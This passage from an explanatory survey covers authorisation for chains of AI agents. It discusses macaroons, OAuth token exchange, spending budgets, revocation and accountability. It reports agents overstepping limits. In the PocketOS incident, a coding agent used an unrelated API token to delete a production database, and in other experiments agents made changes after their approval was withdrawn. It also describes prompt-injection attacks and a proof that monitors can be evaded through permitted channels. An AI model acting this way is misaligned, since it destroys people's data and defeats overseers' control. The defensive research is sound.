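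Wrappers work where a runtime system prevents programs from inventing references. F, G and the payment service share no such system, so between them a capability has to travel as data, protected by cryptography. Birgisson and colleagues designed the *macaroon* for this in 2014. It is a credential to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that computes a short tag from a key and a message. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, and the tag does not reveal the key. If the payment service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*, the tags develop like this:

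s₀ = HMAC(K, *id*)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "approved suppliers only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $5,000")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before Thursday")

Alice adds the first two caveats and gives O the text together with s₂. O adds the Thursday deadline, using s₂ as the key, and gives P the identifier, all three caveats and s₃, but not s₂. When P presents these, the service recomputes the tags from K and compares the last one with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

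To remove the Thursday deadline, P would have to present s₂, which it cannot recover from s₃. P can add a fourth caveat, but "at most $9,000" would have no effect, because "at most $5,000" still applies. A macaroon therefore satisfies the assumption about narrowing without anyone having to compare a child's grant with its parent's.

This simple design limits what F can learn about who did what. An HMAC tag does not identify the party that computed it, so the finished macaroon does not show whether Alice or O set the deadline. Only a party that has K can verify the chain. A basic macaroon is also a bearer credential, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

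Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify them. A Biscuit is a series of signed blocks that contain facts, rules and checks in a form of Datalog. Each block includes a new public key, and the holder uses the matching private key to sign the next block. Later blocks can add checks, all of which must succeed, but they cannot supply facts to satisfy checks in earlier blocks. Holders generate a new key pair for each block, so a block still does not identify its author unless the system adds a separate signature.

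### Token exchange in OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets people give one application access to their data in another without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it to cases in which one service calls another for a user. It is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A program sends a token server a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is making the request for, and optionally an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will act. The server returns a new token to use with another service.

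The specification distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If P impersonates Alice, services that receive the token cannot tell P from Alice within the rights the token covers. If Alice delegates to P, P keeps its own identity, and the token usually names both. In the 1993 calculus, impersonation resembles a limited form of "P speaks for Alice", and delegation is closer to "P for Alice". The server's policy determines which kind of token P receives, and so whether the payment service receives P's name.

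A delegation token can also list earlier actors. It names the current actor in a field called *act*, which can contain another *act* field for the previous actor. After two exchanges, a token might have Alice as its subject, P as the current actor and O nested inside. However, the specification tells services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe the earlier actors as "informational only". A service that follows this rule can treat P acting for Alice differently from Alice herself. It cannot refuse a payment because O was in between, although a service that uses the 1993 calculus can.

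Token exchange does not require the new token to be narrower either. The program can request a scope, and the server decides what to grant. A scope is a list of text labels, such as "payments", whose meaning each service defines. After the exchange, extending the old token does not normally extend the new one, and whether revoking the old token cancels the new one depends on the implementation. An administrator can configure the server to issue only narrower tokens, but then the theorem depends on that configuration, and P's token does not prove that the server was configured this way. Muruaga similarly objects that OAuth can record a chain of delegations without narrowing the authority passed along it.

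Prasad and colleagues propose six profiles to standardise how servers preserve and validate the path. The profiles differ in how much of the path a token discloses and in whether the path is only declared or also verified. This would let the payment service check that O was in the chain, but that check would not establish whether O's grant to P was narrow enough.

### Designs for agents in 2026

Several designs for agents enforce narrowing directly. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a request to pass on wider authority counts as malformed. The verifier works back from the last agent to the root, checking the signature, the narrowing and any revocation at every hop, and never relies on an earlier finding that the chain was valid. F could also set rules about which types of agent may delegate to which, so that an orchestrator can appoint buying agents but not the reverse. The *Agent Delegation Profile*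 (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, likewise requires a check at every link. A service that checked only the last link would miss an intermediary that had extended its own deadline.

Tallam instead computes an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the unexpired capabilities along its chain. If O tried to give P a limit of $9,000, *AGENTCAP* would reject the delegation, while Tallam's rule would give P a limit of $5,000. Rejection stops the work but exposes the mistake at once. Under Tallam's rule the purchase goes ahead, and people may not notice that O tried to grant more than it had.

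Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from contract law, in which one party can delegate to another a duty owed to a third. They treat delegation as a contractual term that a system evaluates at each request, and they distinguish types of delegation that have different consequences for permissions and accountability. A term can include conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". The system stores people, agents, resources and delegations as a graph, and a request succeeds only if valid delegations connect the agent to the resource and the existing rules also allow it. F could therefore keep its purchasing rules and add the rules for agents on top. Unlike a contract, the software handles only permission and does not transfer a duty.

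Muruaga's design adds a *delegation budget* to the scope. At the start of a session the infrastructure sets six ceilings: on delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. Agents cannot negotiate these ceilings, which can only fall along the chain. Blast radius is a measure of potential damage. Each resource r has a value blast(r) between 0 and 1, and an agent can use r only if r is in its scope and

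blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

where β_max is the agent's ceiling and β_consumed is what the chain has used so far. Suppose that paying a supplier counts as 0.2 and editing the supplier list as 0.7, that the ceiling is 1, and that O has used 0.4. P inherits the 0.4 and has 0.6 left, so it cannot edit the list even if its scope includes it.

Muruaga proves by induction that the set of resources within reach never grows from one hop to the next. Narrowing scopes is not enough to guarantee this, because if P's consumption started from zero, P could edit the list when O no longer could. Each agent must therefore inherit at least what its delegator has consumed. The proof has no such condition for agents working side by side, like the three buying agents. None of the six ceilings limits money, but F could have stopped the second payment by setting a ceiling of one irreversible effect, provided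 that all three agents shared one count.

Tokens that last as long as an agent runs give it authority even between tasks. *AIP* (2026) introduces the Agent Identity Protocol, which instead binds each token to an invocation. The protocol uses a JSON Web Token, a signed data record, for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. *InterSAGE* (2026) objects that the verifier has to run a Datalog engine to reject a bad token. Its competing protocol records an agent's widest permissible authority in a certificate signed at the start, so later narrowing needs only set intersection and signature checks. This is simpler, but Datalog can express conditions that a plain list cannot, such as allowing a payment only if a specified party certifies the agent requesting it.

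A permission to call a payment tool does not specify who gets the money, so the model that Wei and Xiong published in November 2026 defines a grant as a set of *effects*. Each effect consists of an action, a resource and sometimes recipients, an amount or both. Every tool call comes with an *effect contract*, a signed list of everything the call could do. If C is the set of effects in the grant and κ(c) is the contract for a call c, the enforcement point allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C. It refuses calls without a known contract, as well as harmless calls whose contracts are too coarse to show that they are harmless.

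In Alice's purchase, the outcome would then depend on the wording of the grant. If the grant listed the suppliers' account numbers and the contract included the account to be paid, the service would refuse a payment to the fraudster's account. If the grant listed only the suppliers' names and let the agents look up the accounts, the same payment could go through. Wei and Xiong prove that outside data cannot add effects to a grant, but it can influence which permitted effects occur. They handle total spending separately from the order on grants, through a ledger in which each payment reserves part of a shared budget before it goes ahead.

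### Tests, and what is in use

Wei and Xiong cite a direct test of narrowing by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, who developed cA2A, which adds narrowing credentials to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different vendors exchange tasks. Their technical report describes checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system rejected hops replayed within a chain and hops spliced in from another chain, and verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop in the test environment. Generated chains are good for finding errors in the code that compares grants, but they do not measure how often people or agents write grants that are too wide to begin with.

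Other implementations are much slower. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) reports 1,200 verification requests on chains of depth 0 to 3, with two credential formats and a blockchain record for some of the chains. Verification took roughly 7 milliseconds at depth 0 and 51 at depth 3, about 14 more per level. All 1,200 requests succeeded, so the results measure speed but don't show whether the system would refuse a bad grant. Even 51 milliseconds would make little difference to a purchase in which language models take seconds on each step.

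*AIP* reports that checking a chain of depth 5 took less than a millisecond on a laptop-class Apple M3 Max processor, with 100 runs at each depth, and that each block added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. The protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which fell into six categories. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests a prototype for a workflow with four parties and a fixed number of hops, which rejected 14 of 15 adversarial scenarios. That experiment left out several conditions that a real service would meet, including simultaneous replays, restarts and agents that find new partners while they work.

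Muruaga tested his design on 3,154 instances, many from AgentDojo and InjecAgent. These are collections of tasks for testing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. He assumed that the attack had already worked and inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on the model's ability to resist the attack. In all four AgentDojo domains, data theft fell to 0%, from between 75% and 100%. Matching actions to a declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The design also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings he measured. These results mainly concern forbidden combinations and declared tasks. He tested delegation itself in 99 scenarios, with chains of depth 2 to 8.

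As of December 2026, the designs are at very different stages:

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Proposed Standard of the IETF |
| Verifiable actor chains | Internet-Draft; the June version expires on 17 December 2026 |
| *Agent Delegation Profile* | Individual Internet-Draft from September 2026 |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Internet-Draft from March 2026, with code in Python and Rust |
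| cA2A | Technical report with tests by its developers |
| *Bounded Agents* | Reference implementation with public code |
| *Overlaying Governance* | Research code, with benchmarks on large synthetic models |
| Wei and Xiong's effects | Formal model with data formats; no measurements in deployed use |

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that OAuth handles a single hop well, but that no deployed standard verifies chains of several hops. Many organisations have not secured even a single hop. According to figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If O and all three buying agents used one such key, the payment service could not tell them apart, and no grant from O to P would change how it handled their requests.

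### From a sentence to a scope

All these designs compare sets, numbers and dates, but Alice gave O a sentence, perhaps "Buy chairs for the new office from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 in total, by Friday." Wei and Xiong define the meaning of a formal policy as the set of acts it permits, which makes two policies easy to compare, since one set either lies within the other or does not. English sentences come with no such set. Sensible people could disagree about whether "buy chairs" includes paying for delivery or leaving a deposit, and Alice herself might change her answer on learning that the best supplier sells chairs only with desks.

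There is also no reliable rule for making a sentence narrower. Every caveat that a holder adds to a macaroon restricts what it permits, but adding words to an instruction can widen it. "Buy chairs and whatever you need to assemble them" permits more than "buy chairs". "Furnish the meeting room for under $2,000" has a lower spending limit than "buy chairs for under $5,000", but it also covers tables and lamps. Part of a task can also require authority that the instruction for the whole task does not mention. To compare prices, for example, P may have to open accounts with three suppliers and accept their terms on F's behalf.

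Someone therefore has to translate the task into scopes before the order on grants can apply. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every allowed action in advance, because agents come up with actions that nobody foresaw. They recommend reusing an organisation's existing access rules to limit which resources an agent can reach. For example, an agent might be able to edit proposals but not budgets. This makes the translation easier, but it does not specify what the agent should do with the proposals.

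Muruaga requires whoever starts the session to declare the intent in advance. The declaration states the objective in words and gives patterns for permitted resources, sequences of permitted actions and a list of prohibitions. The system checks that the declared resources are within the agent's scope, and later matches each request against the patterns. Both checks use the patterns, so if Alice's patterns do not fit her written objective, the system will enforce the patterns. Coarse categories also let unwanted actions through. If "pay" is one type of action, the system cannot distinguish a payment for chairs from a payment for a director's holiday unless the resource patterns separate them.

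The protocols that agents use to pass on tasks do not yet help much with this. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project for agent infrastructure, points out that an A2A task carries no declared intent. AGNTCY's access control can enforce *standing authority*, which an agent holds whatever it is working on, but authority bound to a particular task is still being designed. G's agents could receive O's request with proof of what they may generally do for F, but with no machine-readable statement of what this purchase was for. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that current technology does not close.

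Each translation can also lose part of the original restriction. In Wei and Xiong's example, a policy that permits sending a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Every step verifies something, but none enforces the limit to that summary and that recipient.

O lost the words "in total" in the same way when it wrote the three grants. The five-part tuple had no place for them, because L limits each holder separately. Whoever chose a format without a shared total had already made a faithful translation impossible, though F might blame O for a poor one.

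## How harm happens although every grant is valid

In Alice's purchase, each payment request came from an agent with a valid grant, and no grant was wider than hers, but F still lost $13,500. The theorem that delegation cannot amplify authority restricts what each agent can do under its own grant, but not what several agents do together. It applies regardless of why an agent acts or what the agent sends to a permitted recipient. It assumes that grants are still in force when agents use them, and it does not cover authority that agents get from elsewhere.

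### Limits that do not add up

The theorem compares each grant with the root separately, and each agent's $5,000 limit is no wider than the root's. But the three buying agents could together spend $15,000, and thirty agents with the same limit could spend $150,000. This problem arises with anything that each act uses up, such as money or storage space. It does not arise with lists, because if every agent may pay only approved suppliers, the group can pay only those suppliers too.

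One repair is to split the budget. A holder with limit L may keep an amount K for itself and pass on limits L₁ to Lₙ only if

K + L₁ + … + Lₙ ≤ L

If every holder follows this rule, total spending under a grant cannot exceed its limit. An agent at the end of a chain can spend at most its own limit. Any other holder can spend only what it kept, and its delegates can spend at most what it passed on, so together they can spend no more than L. Repeating this step back to the root shows that total spending under Alice's grant cannot exceed $5,000.

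The drawback is that one agent cannot use money allotted to another. With an equal split, each buying agent could spend $1,666, so an agent that found suitable chairs for $4,500 could not buy them, although Alice's budget would cover the price. O could cancel the grants and issue new ones, but would first have to make sure that nobody had already spent the money. The payment service also cannot check the split from P's credential, which does not show the other agents' limits. It has to trust O's arithmetic or consult a register of O's grants.

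The alternative is a shared counter, like the ledger Wei and Xiong propose, from which every payment must reserve money before it goes ahead. Any of the agents can then use the whole budget. The counter must check the balance and subtract the payment in one indivisible step, since otherwise two agents could both read "$5,000 left" and each pay $4,500. In Alice's purchase, the counter would have allowed one payment and blocked the other two, so F would have lost $4,500 to the fraudster instead of $13,500.

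With a budget counter, payment services can no longer approve a request by checking its credential alone, and that ability is a main attraction of macaroons and Biscuit tokens. If the counter fails, all purchases stop, and if an agent crashes after reserving money, nobody can use that money until the reservation expires. Agents may also block each other's requests. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had sixteen programs try to change the same record at once, with each request valid for only one version of the record. One request in sixteen succeeded, while all of them succeeded when the programs worked on separate records and had ten seconds to finish. A budget counter can be less strict, because a $100 payment can usually still go ahead after another payment has changed the balance.

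Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The problem also affects information. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) points out that a user may have the right to see two datasets but not what they reveal when combined. He cites an attack that divides a legitimate request into subtasks that each look harmless but together violate security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A counter helps little here, because facts have no common unit to add up. One system Tallam describes records which messages, tool calls and results depend on which others, and applies rules to the whole graph. It raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

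### Acts that fit the grant and defeat its aim

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor's web page contains text telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the agent's authority, but together they defeat the purpose of comparing quotes.

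Economists would call the overpayment an *agency cost*, a loss that arises because an agent's decisions differ from those its principal would have made. With human managers, the usual explanation is that they have interests of their own. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that an AI agent has none, and they trace the loss to three gaps. The principal cannot write down everything they want, the agent acts on sources the principal never sees, and the principal sees the results but not the reasoning behind them.

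These gaps recur at every hop. If each hop preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the loss after k hops is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.03, the loss is 5.9% after two hops (as in Alice's chain), 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual and the value of ε as illustrative. They say that how such losses compound along real chains is an open question.

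Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the hops fail independently, but agents built on the same model may well misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. With a 3% error rate at each hop, a chain of ten hops would lose the intent 3% of the time if the mistakes always coincided and 30% of the time if they never did. The true figure must lie between these extremes, so 26.3% is close to the worst case.

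The error rate probably varies along the chain, however. Later agents may make more mistakes because they work from summaries of summaries and have less of the original request to check their instructions against. The formula also treats every loss as permanent, but an agent that can read Alice's own words might restore what an earlier agent dropped. Finally, the formula describes a single line of agents, while real chains branch. O's single mistake affected all three buying agents at once. If each had instead misunderstood the budget independently, with a 3% chance each, all three would have done so in about one in 37,000 purchases.

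Darapaneni and colleagues recommend attenuation because it keeps the loss at any later hop within the scope granted at the first. This limits the damage one misguided agent can do but does not make misunderstandings rarer.

Another remedy is to write the purpose into the grant. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, a program outside the language model that checks every action an agent proposes. Each grant has a purpose such as "contract.summarize", and a delegate can receive only the same purpose or a narrower one, such as "contract.summarize/format". The monitor can compare these labels reliably, but orders for overpriced and reasonably priced chairs would have the same label. Tallam describes a more detailed approach called PAuth, which uses the task description to work out which calls each service should receive. In tests, it completed every legitimate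 task and raised a warning for every planted attack.

People can also review some of the agent's acts. Darapaneni and colleagues model how many. Let a be the share of acts that go ahead without review, c the cost of reviewing one act, h the expected harm of an unreviewed act, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread through further unreviewed acts. The expected cost per act is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

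If h is at least as large as c, people should review everything. If h is smaller and β is positive, the cost is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at a = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose a review costs $10, the expected harm is $5 and β is 1.5. Then a = 1/3, so people should review two acts out of three. Nobody has measured h or β for agents in real use. The model also assumes that a review prevents the harm, but a reviewer at F who saw an approved supplier's name and a price of $4,500 would probably have let the payment through.

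### The confused deputy

Suppose anyone at F can ask an accounts program to save a report under a name of their choice, and the program also has the right to change the payroll file. An employee with no right to change that file can enter its name as the report's name and make the program overwrite it. This is the confused deputy problem, which object capabilities address.

With AI agents, a piece of text can take the employee's role. Surapani and colleagues describe planted instructions as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on content from a tool endpoint with the human user's authority. The fraudster in Alice's purchase needed only a false account number, without any instructions. Every request came from an authorised agent, which is all the theorem requires.

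Object capabilities could have prevented this fraud. If F's supplier list had contained unforgeable payment references, which the payment service issued only for accounts it had verified, the fraudster could have altered the list but could not have created a reference to a new account. The scheme's security would depend on how well the payment service verified accounts.

A more general fix is to check whether the content that prompted an action was allowed to prompt it. Surapani and colleagues want the enforcement point to do this by consulting the provenance graph as well as the delegation graph. An agent could then use a stranger's email as a source of facts for a summary, but not to decide where to send money. This is difficult in practice because agents receive data and instructions in the same stream of text. Suppliers also have legitimate reasons to send new bank details, so F would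 have to decide which sources may change them.

Training models to ignore planted instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that they will. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two small open models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 45 tasks that contained such instructions. The models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases, respectively. Larger models may resist better, but any model's behaviour can change with a new prompt or version. Even perfect resistance would not prevent some of the other failures. Tallam stresses that authorisation can fail in normal operation without an attacker, as it did when O gave three agents the whole budget.

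### Leaks through a permitted channel

The monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built blocked all 86 of those proposals. Each grant records its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, the permitted operations and destinations, how much further the holder may delegate, and whether it has been revoked. It has no spending limit or expiry date. The 45 tasks combined five office workflows, three places to plant instructions and three kinds of violation: sending data to a forbidden destination, widening a delegate's authority, and acting after revocation. In every task the attacker asked for something outside the grant, so a monitor that worked as designed would block the resulting proposals.

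A harder case is an attacker who stays within the grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on all monitors whose decisions depend only on the holder, the purpose, the declared kind of data, the operation, the destination and the chain of grants. If an outsider can see at least one permitted destination, an agent can send that outsider a secret with the monitor's approval.

The proof considers two messages to this destination, one harmless and one containing the secret. They have the same holder, purpose, declared data, operation, destination and chain, so the monitor must treat them alike. Since it allows the harmless message, it also allows the one containing the secret. Narrowing grants further therefore cannot help as long as the destination remains permitted. This result depends on the two messages having the same data label. A monitor that reliably tracked labels could stop an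 agent from sending a customer record where only contract clauses may go, but not from sending the wrong contract clause.

Alice's purchase includes a channel of this kind. If payments can carry a short note that the supplier will read, P could write F's maximum budget in the note. To the service, this would be a permitted payment of a permitted amount to an approved supplier.

The experiments are consistent with the proof. In 45 attacked runs with several rounds of conversation, the agents leaked data 38 times without the monitor and 9 times with it. All nine leaks occurred in code reviews, where the agents were permitted to post comments that outsiders could read. The agents also completed all 45 matching tasks that were not attacked. Tran-Truong and colleagues then designed 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agents' authority. Three succeeded against the monitor, again through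 code-review comments, and 18 succeeded when nothing restricted the agents.

A simple list of permitted destinations also let only three of the 26 attacks through. In ten further cases, an agent either acted after someone had cancelled its task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The monitor blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

Some program or person has to examine the content to close the remaining channel. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate messages, because summarising a confidential contract for its owner means sending confidential text. They therefore recommend combining the monitor with explicit rules about who may release which information, and with checks on content sent to destinations that outsiders can see.

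The monitor also cannot correct a root grant that is too wide. When the researchers added one external destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded.

### Authority that ends too late

On Thursday morning, Alice cancels O's grant. P should lose its authority to pay if its only grant came through O, but keep it if F also authorised P directly. Before the cancellation, the two situations look alike because O and P can both pay in either case.

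*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a list of current permissions can hide a very large number of such differences. Suppose a root and N other parties form a line in which each party delegates to the next, and any selection of direct grants that skip ahead along the line is then added. The extra grants do not change who has authority now, because the line already reaches everyone. But if someone later cancels every other grant to the recipient of a particular extra grant, the recipient can still act only if that extra grant exists. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, so 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different situations share the same current permissions. A system must distinguish all of them to answer every future question correctly.

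For 1,000 agents this takes at least 499,500 bits, or about 62 kilobytes, which any database can store. The problem arises when an agent relies on a summary of the history. Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after the same revocation. Given the full histories, GPT-5.6 answered correctly for both histories in 30 of 32 pairs. Given summaries of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), it did so in none of them. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so the failures came from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

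Four open models did little better with summaries, getting 0 to 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted service also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 right. Models were also unreliable at keeping their own notes. Two of them answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly from notes they had updated as events arrived, but 94 and 88 from an exact record of the grants, which would have fitted into the same space.

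Choi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the record outside the model and checking it before each act takes effect. In two runs of 128 episodes, agents attempted eight unauthorised acts. All eight took effect when the check was only advisory, and none did when it was binding. The binding check did not improve the agents' judgement, and they kept proposing forbidden acts.

Even an exact record does not help if the check comes too early. If the payment service confirms P's grant at 10:00 and Alice cancels it at 10:01, the service may still move the money at 10:02. Santos-Grueiro found related flaws, all since fixed, in 17 published security notices for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved running it. In the other twelve, the approval had never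 covered what the product did, such as running an approved command in a different directory. Thirteen of the notices concern OpenClaw, so they do not show how common such flaws are in general.

His proposal, *commit-time authorization*, moves the check to the moment when the act becomes permanent. The service then needs a live grant for exactly this act, and confirmation that the facts behind the approval still hold and that any required earlier steps are complete. All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Otherwise the service might accept an old but still live approval alongside proof that a supplier's record is current, even though nobody with a live approval has seen the current record. If Alice's approval had named a version of the supplier record, the service would have refused to pay once the bank details changed. But the check would have passed if the fraudster had changed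 them before she approved.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost authority. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when no check stopped the agent.

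| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. Without a signal, the agents could not discover some of the changes. They could have found 14 others with their ordinary reading tools, but GPT-5.6 still went ahead in 8 of these cases and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 most because GPT-5.6 used it in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12.

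Ordinary measures of success can miss these failures. In a separate test with three customer-service tasks, the official scoring program gave full marks to changes the agents made after losing their authority, because it checked only the final state of the database. In coding tasks, three models published working code to a production system in all 12 runs in which they had lost permission to do so. With commit-time checks, they published no code to production, and in 11 of 12 runs with an unannounced revocation they used a test system for which they had separate permission.

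The check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. The check is harder to guarantee when one company controls the approval and another carries out the act, as with F and the payment service. In that case, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires after a set time, and the act can still go ahead if Alice cancels before it expires. A shorter period reduces this risk but also stops legitimate requests. In one test with sixteen simultaneous workers, almost none managed to use their reservations within a tenth of a second.

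Expiry times are especially weak against fast agents. An agent that makes ten payments a second with a token valid for a minute could make 600 payments after losing its authority. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that limiting the number of uses works better. If the agent must renew its authority after every five payments, it can make at most five unauthorised ones, however fast it works.

### Authority that an agent finds

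On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses, but the agent used it to delete the production volume in a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

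The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Nobody had delegated to the agent the right to delete the database, but the token was a bearer credential, so Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid token. The theorem about delegation does not cover this case, because the agent's authority came from a separate grant that Crane had made for another purpose. Narrowing the agent's own permissions would not have changed what the token allowed.

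Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that he had no warning that a token for web addresses could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone would presumably have protected the production data. But neither mentions an ordinary token limited to managing web addresses, which is all the job required.

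The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive actions that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this a confession, but a model generates such an explanation after the act, and it may not reflect what led to the act. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are advice and that the systems the agent calls have to provide enforcement. This conclusion does not depend on whether the agent's explanation is accurate.

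One such measure is to tie each credential to its holder. Tran-Truong and colleagues built a monitor that refuses a grant unless its named holder presents it. This would stop an agent with its own identity from using a developer's token, but not an agent running under the developer's identity, as coding agents on a personal computer often do. Railway also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that are not kept in files, so agents have fewer credentials to find.

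Railway's main fix was to make deletion reversible. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but requests through the programming interface took effect at once. After the incident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) that those requests now have the same delay. An agent with a stolen or forgotten token can still order a deletion, but the owner has two days to notice and reverse it. F could similarly hold payments to recently changed bank accounts for two days, though it would then pay some honest suppliers late.

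## Accountability: what the record of a chain can prove

To recover any of its $13,500, F has to convince other people of what happened. Most of its evidence will be records, such as grants, signed messages and logs. F might use them to prove four things.

| Proposition | In Alice's purchase | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A party held authority | P could spend up to $5,000 with approved suppliers | A valid grant that P presented |
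| One party delegated to another | O appointed P | A grant to P that O signed |
| A party produced an output | G's system released P's request to pay the altered account | A signature over the exact text of the request |
| A party's error caused the harm | F would have kept its money if P had checked the account number | A reconstruction of what would otherwise have happened |

A credential can support only the propositions about authority and delegation. O issued P's grant before P acted, so the grant cannot show what P later wrote or paid. Many credentials, including macaroons and the token in the PocketOS case, do not even establish delegation.

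### Can capabilities assign blame?

An access control list attaches a user's name to every action, so the system can log whom to blame and suspend that user's access. But a program usually runs with all of its user's rights, so a card game could delete the user's files. Capabilities allow much narrower grants, but a service honours a capability no matter who presents it, so the service has no name to log. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) described this as a criticism of capabilities that nobody had yet refuted and that had led some designers to give them up.

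They wanted one system to combine narrow permissions, which keep damage repairable, with a log that identifies who caused it. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because nobody can alter the page history. If someone vandalises a page, the owner restores it and blocks the person named in the log.

Their protocol, Horton, attaches a responsible party to each capability. In the paper's example, Alice (not F's purchasing manager) can use services that belong to Bob and Carol. She wants to send Bob a message that gives him access to Carol's service, say a wiki page. Two small programs stand between each pair of parties: a *proxy* on the caller's side, which logs who is responsible for serving a request, and a *stub* on the receiving side, which logs who is responsible for making it. Carol's stub for Alice is labeled "Alice", and Carol blames Alice for whatever arrives through it.

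If Alice gave Bob direct access to that stub, his messages would arrive through it too. Carol would blame Alice if Bob vandalised the page, and she could stop him only by cutting Alice off as well. Alice can avoid this by introducing Bob to Carol:

1. Alice's proxy asks Carol's stub to create access for Bob.
2. Carol creates a new stub with the label "Bob".
3. Carol wraps the access to this stub in a package that only Bob can open, and returns the package to Alice.
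4. Alice sends the package to Bob with her message and tells him that the service is Carol's.
5. Bob opens the package and creates a proxy with the label "Carol".

Carol can now blame Bob for what he does and shut off his stub without affecting Alice. Bob can blame Carol if her service is unreliable.

The package has to prevent two kinds of deception. If Alice could open it, she could use the new stub herself, and Carol would blame Bob. If Carol sealed the access so that only Bob could open it, Alice could replace the package with her own, leading to a fake service, and Bob would blame Carol for the results. Carol's package therefore contains only a way to request the access. Bob uses it to send back a box that only Carol can open, and Carol delivers the access through that box.

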